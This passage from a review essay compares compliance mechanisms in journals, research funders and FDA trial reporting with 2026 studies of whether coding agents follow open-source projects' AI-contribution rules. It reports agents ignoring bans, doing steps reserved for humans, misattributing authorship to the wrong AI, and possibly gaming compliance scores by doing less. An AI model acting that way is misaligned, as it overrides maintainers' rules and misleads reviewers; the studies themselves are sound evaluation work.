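| *BMJ Open* added an expert check | The expert, every time | 18 points |
| The Nature journals required a checklist during revision | Unclear | 48 points |

The studies looked at different items, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between about 3 points and 17 or more. That gap supports the idea that completing a form does little unless someone compares it with the manuscript. It is harder to tell whether the Nature journals fit this pattern, because nobody outside them knows how thoroughly their editors checked, and the NPQIP team never saw the completed forms. Their gain was larger than *BMJ Open*'s partly because they had more room to improve. Their papers started at about 8% on the four matters, whereas *BMJ Open*'s started with more than half of the eight items.

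Complying was also easy at the Nature journals, since one sentence saying that nobody had worked blind was enough. But authors at *PLOS ONE* could have written a similar sentence about randomisation, and only 42% of those with the checklist said whether they had randomised, compared with 29% of those without it. Editors at the Nature journals probably insisted on answers, or at least authors expected them to. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* mentions considerable investment in working with authors to get the checklist completed. Authors close to publishing in *Nature* also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate.

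Only the *BMJ Open* trial compares checked and unchecked forms within one journal, and its expert both found the gaps and told authors precisely how to fill them. We therefore can't tell how well authors would have done if they had learned only that their paper had failed. A failed test could similarly stop a coding agent's work and show which calculation went wrong.

An agent can complete a checklist as easily as an author can. If it confirms that a new program follows every hard constraint but nobody tests the program, its confirmation deserves about as much trust as the unchecked forms at *PLOS ONE*.

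Some evidence supports helping authors earlier instead. Blanco and colleagues mention a writing tool based on CONSORT that moderately improved reporting in a trial, but also a web tool for the revision stage that made no difference. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tried building the guideline into templates that authors could use from the start, and found no reliable benefit. GROUNDING.md also relies on supplying the rules early, but authors can ignore a template, and agents may be more or less likely than people to ignore the rules they are given.

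### The cost of checking, and automated checks

The main obstacle to checking manuscripts is labour. The expert at *BMJ Open* averaged 87 minutes per paper on only eight items, and the ARRIVE checklist is much longer than that. Even at the *BMJ Open* rate, checking the 5,000 animal papers that *PLOS ONE* published each year would take 7,250 hours, or about four full-time jobs. Less senior staff could do some of the work. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers with an online tool spotted poor reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The study did not measure whether authors then fixed the problems.

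Software is the obvious way to reduce the work of checking, but no trial seems to have tested yet whether an automated check at submission improves the published paper. Recent studies mostly test the software itself. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, had three language models score 20 published trials on 37 points to see how consistent the models were. Having a language model write the text doesn't guarantee compliance. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* cites a study in which abstracts that GPT wrote from full trial reports were more readable than the originals but followed CONSORT much less closely.

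Even a fairly accurate software check could create extra work for editors if it blocked papers. The NPQIP team tested simple text-matching software and found that, for some items, it correctly recognised more than 80% of the papers that reported a precaution and more than 80% of those that didn't. Suppose both rates are exactly 80% and that 60 papers in 100 mention blinding. The software would catch 32 of the 40 that don't, but it would also wrongly flag 12 that do. Authors could ignore a mistaken reminder, but if the software blocked submission, an editor would have to deal with each of those 12 papers.

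People make mistakes on the same task. In IICARus, pairs of trained assessors nearly always agreed on whether a paper's title named the species. They agreed no more often than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis, such as a single animal or a whole litter. In the NPQIP study, agreement ranged from 50% to 98% depending on the question, and the team recommended testing each item of a new checklist for agreement among its likely users. Proteomics researchers could test their hard constraints the same way. Before any agent has to refuse work over "valid" FDR control, they could give several experts the same 20 programs and check whether they agree on which ones use it.

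## Funder requirements with and without penalties

A journal loses most of its hold over authors once it publishes their paper, but a funder that pays a grant in yearly instalments can keep checking that researchers comply. In 2013 the NIH began withholding instalments from researchers whose papers were not free to read. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine companies and researchers who don't post the results of their clinical trials, but its public list of cases contains no fines.

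### From a request to a requirement

In May 2005 the NIH began asking the researchers it funds to deposit their accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central, its free online archive. The NIH (2009) estimated that its funding leads to about 80,000 papers a year, and that it collected 19% of them while deposit was voluntary. Albanese's *Is the NIH Mandate Working?* gives a voluntary rate of 4%. The two figures may count different things, since the NIH included papers from all sources, such as publishers.

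Congress then made deposit compulsory for papers accepted from 7 April 2008. In the first five months, the NIH received an estimated 56% of new papers. *Open Access Mandates* (Poynder, 2012) confirmed the rates up to 2012 in an interview with the agency. The latest figure in the table comes from Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open-access policy* (2014).

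| Date | Rule | Papers deposited |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Voluntary | 19% |
| End of 2008 | Compulsory, with reminders | 49% |
| End of 2009 | Compulsory, with reminders | 70% |
| Spring 2012 | Compulsory, with reminders | 75% |
| April 2014 | Compulsory, with payments held back | 82% |

(The 49% is lower than the estimate for the first five months, perhaps because the NIH calculated the two differently.)

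Most of the rise therefore came before the NIH began routinely withholding money. Journals had much less success with their microarray mandates, which left about half of the datasets missing. One reason is that depositing a manuscript takes far less work than preparing a dataset, and many publishers do it for their authors. Alicia Wise of the publisher Elsevier estimated, in a comment on Poynder's interview, that more than 60% of the manuscripts in the archive came from journals whose publishers did this.

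The NIH also improved its submission system in June 2008, two months after the mandate began, so that the head of a project could delegate the whole submission. It is therefore hard to say how much of the rise the mandate caused. But convenience alone was clearly not enough, because publishers could already submit manuscripts in bulk under the voluntary policy, and compliance still reached only 19%.

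From 25 May 2008, the mandate also required anyone who cited one of these papers in an NIH application or progress report to give its archive number, so staff could spot a missing number without reading the paper. The NIH told Poynder that it could attach conditions to a grant or bar someone from future awards, and that its institutes sent letters to researchers who hadn't complied, but it kept no statistics on any of these measures.

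### Holding back the next payment

In November 2012 the NIH (2012) announced that it would start delaying "non-competing continuation" awards, the yearly instalments of grants that researchers have already won. Researchers list their papers in an annual progress report, using an account that tracks whether each one is in PubMed Central. If a listed paper isn't there, the system emails the researcher. The NIH holds back the next instalment until the researcher proves that the paper is in the archive or gives a good reason why it isn't, such as the death of its only author.

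This is a blocking check that takes the funder little work, because a computer runs it and the researcher has to supply the proof. But it depends on researchers listing all their papers. They must certify that the list is complete, and they have a reason to be honest, since an unlisted paper doesn't count towards the grant's output.

The delay affects the project and its institution, even if the person in charge did not help write the missing paper. Grant holders have to track every paper from their award, including other people's, much as someone who directs a coding agent would be responsible for its mistakes.

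Researchers reacted before the delays began in July 2013. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) reports that they approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive in May, compared with a monthly average of 5,100 in 2011–12. Many of the May manuscripts were probably older papers that authors had neglected.

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, became stricter at about the same time. Papers it funded had to be free to read within six months of publication, but Chemistry World's *UK charitable foundation will cut the grants of scientists* reports that 45% still weren't, more than five years into the policy. Wellcome began to withhold the final payment of a grant, refuse new grants to researchers in breach and leave papers that weren't free out of applicants' track records. It withheld 63 payments in about a year (the NIH didn't count how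 many it had delayed), and compliance rose from 55% in March 2012 to 69% in April 2014.

At the NIH the gain was small next to what the mandate had already achieved. If the number of papers stayed at 80,000 a year, the two increases would be:

$$\text{voluntary to compulsory: } (0.75 - 0.19) \times 80{,}000 = 44{,}800 \text{ papers a year}$$

$$\text{after payments were held back: } (0.82 - 0.75) \times 80{,}000 = 5{,}600 \text{ papers a year}$$

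The gains look larger as a share of the papers that were still missing. The NIH recovered 7 of the 25 percentage points it was missing (28%), and Wellcome recovered 14 of 45 (31%). By then, both funders were dealing with people who had ignored years of reminders.

### Other reasons for the rise

The penalty may not account for all of the NIH's seven-point increase. Compliance had already risen by five points between the end of 2009 and the spring of 2012, and might have kept rising without it.

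In January 2013, the NIH also gave universities a database for tracking compliance. According to NIH's *Public Access Compliance Monitor*, an institution could use it to see the status of every paper the agency thought the institution was responsible for. In *Helping Principal Investigators Comply with the NIH Public Access Policy*, Levett recounts how a library at George Washington University used the database to find missing papers and help researchers deposit them. The university's compliance rate rose from 73% to 92% in four months.

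The surge in May 2013 came four months after the tool and two months before the penalty, so the timing fits either explanation. The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle. Levett's library took on the work because it recognised the consequences of non-compliance, and a list of missing papers is much more useful to a university that could lose money over them.

A general move towards free publication can't explain the NIH's high rates. *June 30, 2014 Dramatic Growth of Open Access* (Sustaining the Knowledge Commons, 2014) found that 66% of articles from NIH grants were free to read after three years, compared with 31% of all articles in PubMed. However, most of that advantage probably dates from before the penalty. *The Dramatic Growth of Open Access* (Morrison, 2013) reports that the share of NIH-funded articles that were free within three years rose from 35% in 2008 to 64%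 in September 2013, when the penalty had been in force for less than three months.

### Differences between funders

Larivière and Sugimoto (2018) compared 12 funders in North America and Europe that require free access. About two-thirds of the 1.3 million papers in their study were free to read, according to Winter's *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada*. The rate was around 90% for the NIH and Wellcome and 23% for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. These figures include papers on journals' own websites, so the 90% isn't directly comparable with the NIH's earlier 82%.

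Larivière and Sugimoto argued that compliance depends more on the funder than on the discipline's customs. The gap between the NIH and the Canadian council is poor evidence for this, because the two fund different subjects. Wareham (2018), in *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?*, notes that compliance in their study was almost complete in biomedicine but lower in the social sciences, chemistry and engineering.

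Canada's health research funder, CIHR, is a fairer comparison with the NIH. About half of the papers it funded were free less than a year after publication. Some of the rest may have been under a publisher's embargo, which the policy allowed for up to 12 months, so the true gap is probably smaller than it looks. Canada also has a mandate, but University Affairs' *Canada is lagging in open access* reports that there is no way to verify compliance in practice and no concrete penalty. Winter adds that CIHR asks researchers for links to their papers, though it is unclear what happens to those who don't provide them.

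Canadian researchers had their own version of PubMed Central, but they deposited only 4% of CIHR-funded studies in it, and it closed in February 2018. An archive can evidently stay almost empty when nobody has to use it, much like the optional sample tables in proteomics.

Larivière and Sugimoto also found higher compliance where researchers had to deposit a paper at publication instead of later, probably because they were still thinking about the project. The NIH has since moved closer to this by abolishing the 12-month embargo in *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024). The change applies to manuscripts accepted since 1 July 2025, according to Becker Medical Library's *NIH Public Access Policy for Publications*. Researchers still prove compliance with an archive number.

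The archive number, like a dataset's accession number, does not guarantee quality. PubMed Central holds retracted papers, which it marks with a banner and a watermark.

### Clinical trials and the unused fine

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of the trial's completion. The first trials covered by its detailed rules had to report in January 2018. The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day.

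DeVito and colleagues (2020) used the registry's data to check all 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and for 63.8% including late results. The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows, so many sponsors missed the deadline only narrowly.

The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and the US government, and about twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. A company that runs dozens of trials can employ someone who knows the rules, whereas a doctor running a single trial may not realise that a deadline has passed. Some sponsors therefore probably missed deadlines because they didn't know the rules or lacked staff, as with the newcomers to microRNA research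 who hadn't heard of MIAME's requirements.

DeVito and colleagues considered a lack of enforcement the likely cause. The FDA first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, then reviews the case again and may issue a public notice of noncompliance. The sponsor then has another 30 days to correct the problem before fines can start.

By July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight notices since April 2021, two of them to individual doctors, and no fines. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* also reported no fines in five years. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more notices, sent in October 2026 to the companies Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. Six of the first eight entries include a later response letter, so a public notice may be enough to settle most cases, but a sponsor is very unlikely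 to get one.

In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders on a larger scale, writing to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or hadn't passed the registry's quality review (FDA, 2026). It asked them to comply voluntarily and said that notices could follow. The ten notices the FDA is known to have issued since 2021 are equal to about one for every 300 trials covered by the reminders.

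The FDA found no results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very likely covers. DeVito and colleagues' figure for 2019 was 36.2%, so reporting may have improved. But King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the agency didn't disclose which years it examined, and if its sample had more old trials, more of them would have had time to report. Late reporting also remains common. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, looked at 6,763 studies of drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to appear on average.

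### Why the FDA finds it harder to act

An empty results page is easy to spot, but someone also has to establish that the law applies to the study. The registry had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and the law doesn't cover most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The law exempts observational studies and the earliest drug trials, for example. Two agencies also split the work, with the NIH running the registry and the FDA enforcing the rules, according to an FDA official whose talk Chapman reported.

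This can't be the whole explanation, because finding likely violations has turned out to be fairly easy. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford, lists overdue trials by sponsor. The institute was still updating the list weekly in November 2026, on the grounds that the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. The FDA's mailing in March shows that the agency can produce such a list too.

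Turning a suspected violation into a penalty takes a lot of work. The FDA has to investigate each case and determine that the sponsor broke the law, and the sponsor loses nothing by waiting in the meantime. At the NIH, researchers have to show compliance before the money arrives, so waiting delays their own funding. A modest penalty that takes effect automatically may therefore improve compliance more than a severe one that requires an official to start a case. The FDA's slides on enforcement also mention "grant funding actions", which could make funding for publicly funded trials depend on compliance, as the NIH does with papers.

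The evidence for this is only suggestive. The FDA has never switched from not imposing fines to imposing them, so there is no before-and-after comparison. Posting a trial's results also takes more work than depositing a finished manuscript, which could explain some of the gap between the two compliance rates regardless of the penalties.

Neither agency's routine check would reveal whether the science is right. The FDA can also penalise anyone who knowingly submits false information, but someone would have to compare the posted results with the trial's own records to find it, because a computer search for empty pages would miss it.

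### Plans for sharing data

The NIH's newest requirement covers data as well as papers. Its 2003 data-sharing policy, which had no visible effect on microarray studies, applied only to awards of at least $500,000 a year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *NIH Data Management and Sharing Policy Going Into Effect* (2023). The NIH (2020) announced the new policy more than two years before it took effect on 25 January 2023. It applies to all NIH-funded research that generates scientific data. Applicants must submit a plan for managing and sharing the data, then follow the version the NIH approves.

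NIH programme staff check that the data management and sharing plan reasonably addresses six required elements, according to *Overview DMSP*, a guide from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. The applicant can revise the plan before the award, when it becomes a condition of the grant. Researchers report their progress every year, and the NIH reviews whether they have kept to the plan. If they have not, the agency may take enforcement action or count the failure against them in future funding decisions. Peer reviewers may comment on the budget for data sharing but not on the plan itself, according to UCLA's *NIH Policy Details*.

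The early evidence is about data management and sharing plans. *Structured data management and sharing plan (DMSP) templates outperformed non-structured ones* reports that 20.7% of the plans at one institution omitted at least one required element. Compliance was 98.9% for describing the type of data but 82.7% for describing the related tools and software. At a more detailed level, only 49.3% of the plans covered how the researchers would generate the data.

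Plans written in a structured template were more complete than other plans, although templates for journal articles had shown no reliable benefit. Unlike an article, a plan is already a form, and a template with a box for each element makes gaps obvious. Researchers who use structured templates may also be more careful, which could explain some of the difference.

These figures don't show whether researchers went on to share their data. The annual review should help, but grants usually run for several years, so many of the datasets in these plans may not be due yet. The smaller grants that the policy now includes also have no comparable baseline from before 2023.

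Checking data will also take more work than checking papers. Every NIH paper belongs in the same archive under the same kind of number, but each data plan can name different files, archives and dates, with legitimate exceptions for reasons such as patient privacy. A programme officer has to read the plan to know what should be there. The NIH could reduce some of this work by asking for the accession number of every promised dataset and withholding the next grant instalment until each number works.

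Suppose a proteomics laboratory promises to deposit its raw files and its list of identified proteins in PRIDE. The funder's officer can open the record and confirm in a few minutes that both are there, but can't confirm from this check that the list's false discovery rate is 1%. Similarly, if a funder ever required grounding documents, an officer could easily confirm that a project had the file, but not that the agent's code followed it.

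## Open-source projects' rules for AI-assisted contributions

Open-source software projects already do something close to what Palmblad and colleagues propose for science. Their communities write rules and expect coding agents to follow them, even if the people directing the agents have never read them. In 2026, two research teams measured how often agents follow such rules.

An open-source project publishes its code so that anyone can use and change it. Contributors submit their changes as pull requests, and the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide whether to merge them. Coding agents have made pull requests much easier to produce but no easier to review. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) mentions that a member of the steering committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code to the project.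 More than 80 developers then petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions.

Most projects that have a policy on AI-assisted code allow it, usually with conditions. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified 281 policies from popular projects. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code, while 14.9% forbade it. About two-thirds (67.3%) required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and 48.8% required contributors to disclose that they had used AI.

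Projects' rules for crediting AI tools contradict each other, so an agent can't comply with all of them through good general habits alone. Apache Kafka accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line. RustPython calls for "Assisted-by" and forbids "Co-authored-by", and contributors to the Requests library must remove any AI co-author tags. Some agents add "Co-authored-by" by default, which breaks the rules of RustPython and Requests.

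These policies penalize the user for poor AI contributions. The most common penalties are closing the pull request without much review and banning the contributor. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, also keep a public list of offenders that other projects can consult. Hora and colleagues counted the penalties that projects threatened, so their figures don't show how often projects carry them out.

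### Four kinds of rule

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, collected 455 rules from 102 communities and sorted most of them into four types:

- **Refuse:** the project bans AI-generated work, so the agent must not contribute.
- **Disclose:** the contribution must state that AI helped to produce it.
- **Verify:** the contributor must run certain checks, such as the project's tests, before submitting.
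- **Hand off:** a human must do a particular step, such as opening the pull request.

Disclosure, verification, refusal and handing off all have counterparts in the proposal for grounding documents. Disclosure is a reporting rule, like those in MIAME, and verification is the closest of the four to a validity rule. Palmblad and colleagues want agents to refuse user requests that break a hard constraint. Handing off resembles leaving a disputed statistical choice to an expert.

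Yang and colleagues built RepoComplianceBench, a benchmark of 106 real bug reports from 49 projects, to test whether agents follow such rules. They chose fairly simple bugs that were fixed only after the project had adopted its rule. In each run, the agent received the bug report and a copy of the project, including its rule files, and had to produce a fix and a pull request description, which were not submitted to the real project.

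They tested four combinations of scaffold and model. Codex ran twice, once with GPT-5.5 and once with the older GPT-5.3-Codex. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a scaffold called OpenCode. There were four conditions:

- **Unaided:** the agent worked on the project as it was.
- **Reminder:** a sentence in AGENTS.md told the agent that AI-assisted contributions had to comply with the project's AI policy.
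- **Quoted rule:** AGENTS.md contained the exact text of the rule.
- **Feedback:** if an unaided run broke the rule, the agent received one message that named the rule and asked it to fix its submission.

The team made sure every scaffold loaded the altered AGENTS.md automatically. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents, as a share of runs.

| Rule | Unaided | Reminder | Quoted rule | After feedback |
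|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Verify | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Hand off | 0% | – | – | 0–33% |

The last column combines runs that complied unaided with runs that complied after the message. For example, Sonnet 4.6 ran the required checks unaided in 11 of 30 runs, and the message worked in 16 of the other 19:

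$$\frac{11 + 16}{30} = 90\%$$

The message itself therefore succeeded 84% of the time. For disclosure, it succeeded in 44% of GPT-5.3-Codex's failed runs and 95% of GPT-5.5's.

Yang and colleagues overstate some of these results. They write in the abstract that agents never refused under any condition, though a few did. In the introduction they report disclosure rates of 77–97% after a reminder, a quotation or feedback, but GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% even with feedback. They also write that all three methods raised verification to 90–100%, but only feedback did so for every agent.

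An agent counted as following a verification rule if it ran any of the required checks, even if the check failed, so a rate of 100% doesn't mean the code passed its checks. To follow a disclosure rule, the agent had to name the right AI company. A refusal counted only if the agent gave the project's ban as its reason. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 of the runs on banned work without a contribution, but none of these counted as refusals because it had failed to solve the problem or given up.

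### Rules that agents never opened

In the unaided condition, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding tasks where the rule was in a file that loads automatically. In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent never opened the file.

Unaided agents therefore acted mostly out of habit when they complied. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs because it normally tests its work, while GPT-5.3-Codex, which normally doesn't, ran them in 4%. Habit is enough when the community wants what the agent would have done anyway, but it would not help with a rule specific to one project or scientific field.

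Quoting the rule raised the disclosure rate from 37% to 77% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5, but didn't improve DeepSeek's. The reminder, which left the agent to find the policy itself, made no difference to Sonnet 4.6's rate. Quoting the rule had almost no effect on verification for any of the four agents.

A note in a contribution guide worked much better for one maintainer. According to Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026), the maintainer of a popular list of AI tools used the note to ask automated agents to add three robot emojis to their pull request titles. In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis. The maintainer guessed that agents had written another eight, which would mean that about 72% of the agents' pull requests followed the note.

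This may be because the agents' whole task was to get an entry onto the list, so the contribution guide was relevant. In RepoComplianceBench the task was to fix a bug, which an agent can do without knowing how the project accepts contributions. The note also contained a trivial request, with faster merging offered in return. A request for a proteomics program is more like the bug fix, because nothing in it would lead the agent to a document about false discovery rates.

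### Adding a step or stopping work

Feedback was very effective when the agent only had to do something extra. GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever ran the required checks before feedback, but after a single message it ran them in all 27 runs that had failed. Its disclosures improved less because it often named the wrong company and signed its work as Claude. DeepSeek sometimes did the same. Yang and colleagues point out that the scaffold has access to the model's name and could fill it in automatically, much as proteomics software can record its own version.

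Feedback seldom led agents to withdraw banned work. Sonnet 4.6 withdrew it in 7 of 30 runs, DeepSeek in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none of 30. In the handoff cases, only DeepSeek changed its behavior after feedback, in 3 of 9 runs.

The handoff result is worse than it looks, because agents often did the step reserved for a human even though the rule was apparently already in their context. Yang and colleagues ran 19 tasks only in the unaided condition because the rule was already in a file that loads automatically. The run totals imply that at most about one handoff task was outside this group, which would also explain why the table has no handoff figures for reminders and quotations.

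Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it. They suspect that training never rewards an agent for stopping, which is plausible but untested. Reluctance to undo finished work can't be the full explanation, because agents also went ahead when the ban was quoted to them before they started. Yang and colleagues also argue that more capable models resist more. The evidence is thin, because the difference between 0 and 2 withdrawals in 30 runs could easily be due to chance.

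Another, more charitable explanation is that the agents were right to continue because the user had asked them to fix the bug. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives authority to users' messages but not to text that a model reads through a tool, unless someone with authority has delegated it. A ban that an agent finds in a contribution guide is therefore information about the project, not an order. Users of open-source software are also free to change their own copy. An agent could reasonably write the fix, mention the ban and let the user decide whether to submit the fix, but Yang and colleagues would have counted this as a violation if the agent had also prepared the pull request.

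This defence has limits. OpenAI also wants the model to consider what the user is trying to achieve, and to push back politely against requests that would harm the user's interests. Someone who could be banned from a project would surely want to hear about the rule first. The defence is weakest for the feedback condition, because under the *Model Spec* a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority. If the feedback counted as a message from the user, GPT-5.5 should have withdrawn its submission. But the feedback may have been ambiguous. Yang and colleagues describe it in one place as asking the agent to fix its submission and in another as asking it to withdraw. An agent told to "fix" something might well try to improve it.

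The numbers are small as well. An agent that never refused in 30 runs could still have a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval:

$$(1 - 0.116)^{30} \approx 0.025$$

An agent that refuses 11.6% of the time would have a 2.5% chance of getting through 30 runs without refusing. For handoff, where most agents had only nine runs, the refusal rate that gives the same chance is 33.6%. None of the four agents refused in a combined 118 unaided runs, so it is very unlikely that all four had refusal rates near 11.6%. But stronger models have come out since, and a company could train its models to treat a justified refusal as a success.

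Palmblad and colleagues got refusals in their proteomics test, so agents will sometimes stop when a loaded file contains a firm instruction to do so. Even so, it would be safer to write hard constraints as extra steps wherever possible. For example, "Refuse to build a search program without valid error control" could become "Add a decoy search to every search program, run this test on it and report the result." The second version gives the agent more work instead of requiring it to stop, and agents in Yang and colleagues' study did extra work far more readily once someone pointed out the omission. This isn't possible for some requests, such as when a user insists on removing the decoys altogether.

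### Correct code that breaks the project's rules

RepoComplianceBench covers only rules about AI. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026) covers project rules in general, including those for tests, documentation and commit messages (short descriptions of each saved change). Its benchmark, SWE-CC, uses the contributor documentation of 12 established projects. A language model extracted 1,759 rules, and the team kept the 823 that were mandatory and that a program could check from a record of the agent's work.

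Each rule has its own program, which checks whether the rule applies and, if so, whether the agent followed it. SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. Its program checks whether the agent made a commit and, if so, counts the characters in that line. Many rules can only be checked approximately. For example, commit messages for Django, a framework for building websites, should be in the past tense. The program accepts verbs that end in "-ed" or appear in a list of 118 irregular forms, and its results matched a reader's judgment on 99.6% of 3,661 commits.

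Two engineers reviewed a sample of 150 of the checks, and the team estimates from their verdicts that about 87% of all the checks correctly represent their rule. Most of the faulty checks applied a rule too widely, so some of the recorded violations are probably false alarms.

Truong and colleagues then gave 500 bug-fixing tasks to four models, each in two scaffolds and under two conditions, for a total of 8,000 runs. In one condition, they gave the agent the web address of the project's guidelines and told it to read them before starting. In the other, they told it to read a local file containing all the extracted rules.

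| | Web address | Local file |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent obtained or opened the rules | 12.6% | 91.6% |
| Applicable rules followed | 52–64% | 57–71% |
| Runs in which the agent fixed the bug | 75–94% | 74–94% |

(The first row is an average. The others give the range across combinations of model and scaffold.)

Agents given only the web address broke 43.1% of the applicable rules. Runs that fixed the bug still broke an average of 7.7 of the 22.6 applicable rules, or 34%. This figure is lower mainly because it counts the roughly one-sixth of applicable rules for which the checks were inconclusive, while the 43.1% excludes them. About half of the violations in these runs happened during the work, such as committing a change without first running the tests, so a reviewer who saw only the finished code would miss them.

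Even when directly instructed to read the guidelines, agents tried to fetch them in only 28.9% of runs. More than half of those attempts retrieved nothing, sometimes because the scaffold cut off the output. In the OpenHands scaffold, GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of runs, while Kimi K2.5 tried in 3.6%.

With the local file, agents almost always found the rules, but compliance rose by less than nine percentage points on average. The gain depended on the kind of rule. In OpenHands, compliance with commit conventions rose from 63% to 90%, while compliance with programming style rules stayed near 84%. Models already write code in the usual style, but they cannot guess that Django requires commit messages in the past tense when most projects do not.

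A grounding document might therefore be most useful where a field's rules differ from what models learned in training. An agent may include decoys in a proteomics search without being told, because so much published code has them. It is more likely to need help with the entrapment formula, which several published studies got wrong.

Agents did worst on the projects' rules about AI, following 15–21% when given the web address and 27–31% when given the local file. This is partly unfair to the agents, because some of these rules require a person to certify that they have read and understood the code, which an agent working alone can't do. But agents often left out disclosures they could easily have made, even though the standard instructions in OpenHands tell them to disclose AI assistance in text they post for people to read.

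A submission can also get a higher compliance rate by doing less. Truong and colleagues describe a one-line commit that triggered six rules and passed them all (100%), and a much fuller submission that triggered 24 and passed 23 (96%), although most maintainers would prefer the second. An agent could similarly improve its score on a grounding document by leaving out the quality-control report that most of the rules apply to.

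### Authors who never read the instructions

Many authors who broke the MIAME rules apparently didn't know them. The agents in these two studies mostly hadn't read their projects' contribution guides either, but for a different reason. Researchers have to find time to read a journal's instructions and may have followed another journal's for years, whereas an agent can read a long file in seconds and has no such habits to overcome. Yang and colleagues think agents don't look at the guide because their goal is to fix the bug, and reading the guide isn't part of that.

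Correcting an agent once may not help in its next session, but a scaffold maker can help every user at once by making a file load automatically. A journal has no comparable way to ensure that every author knows its instructions.

Neither benchmark gave the same tasks to human contributors, so we don't know whether the agents do worse than people, or by how much. Hora and colleagues cite a study which found that most projects deviated from their own contribution guidelines. Some of the rules that agents broke may be ones that maintainers no longer care about.

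Whatever the reason for a violation, a project can block the contribution before it is merged. Yang and colleagues advise projects that are serious about a ban to use a check that blocks the merge, a compulsory human review or a program that closes AI-written pull requests. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label pull requests that seem fully automated, and these close after three days unless a person replies. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) proposes that each project publish a file, readable by agents and software, that lists the evidence a contribution needs and the conditions that should block it.

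All of these rules work only because maintainers control what enters the project. A scientist who asks an agent for a new analysis program may never send the code to anyone. The first outsider to look at the work could be a reviewer who sees only the results, months after the program produced them.

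## How far coding agents follow the instruction files they are given

In the bug-fixing tests, most of the rules that agents broke were ones they had never opened. A scaffold can load a grounding document at the start of every session, but the agent may still break its rules. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents follow the rules in a loaded file.

### Rules that agents always or never follow

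Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the instructions in context files with the code that agents later committed to the same projects. They examined 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 projects. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and identified 6,552 that were explicit, called for a concrete action and would leave evidence in the committed files. For example, "Run the linter" fails the last test because the files don't show whether the agent ran that code-checking tool.

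Another model then tried to write a small checking program for each of these instructions. It succeeded for 4,123, and 2,053 of those applied to at least one commit. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but very few instructions had a rate close to that average.

| How often agents followed the instruction | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In every applicable commit | 1,116 | 54.4% |
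| In some | 171 | 8.3% |
| In none | 766 | 37.3% |

An average compliance rate doesn't show whether agents follow some rules always and others never. Suppose a project has ten rules. If agents follow each one 60% of the time, a reviewer who watches any rule for long enough will see lapses. If they always follow six and never follow the other four, the average is still 60%, but a reviewer who checks only one of those six will see none, however many commits they read.

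Spot checks can therefore mislead. Someone who checks three instructions at random from the mix that Voria and colleagues found has about a one in four chance of picking none that are never followed ($0.627^3 \approx 0.25$). Testing every rule once would be much more informative. A proteomics group with twenty hard constraints would probably learn more by testing each one once than by testing the false discovery rate (FDR) rule twenty times.

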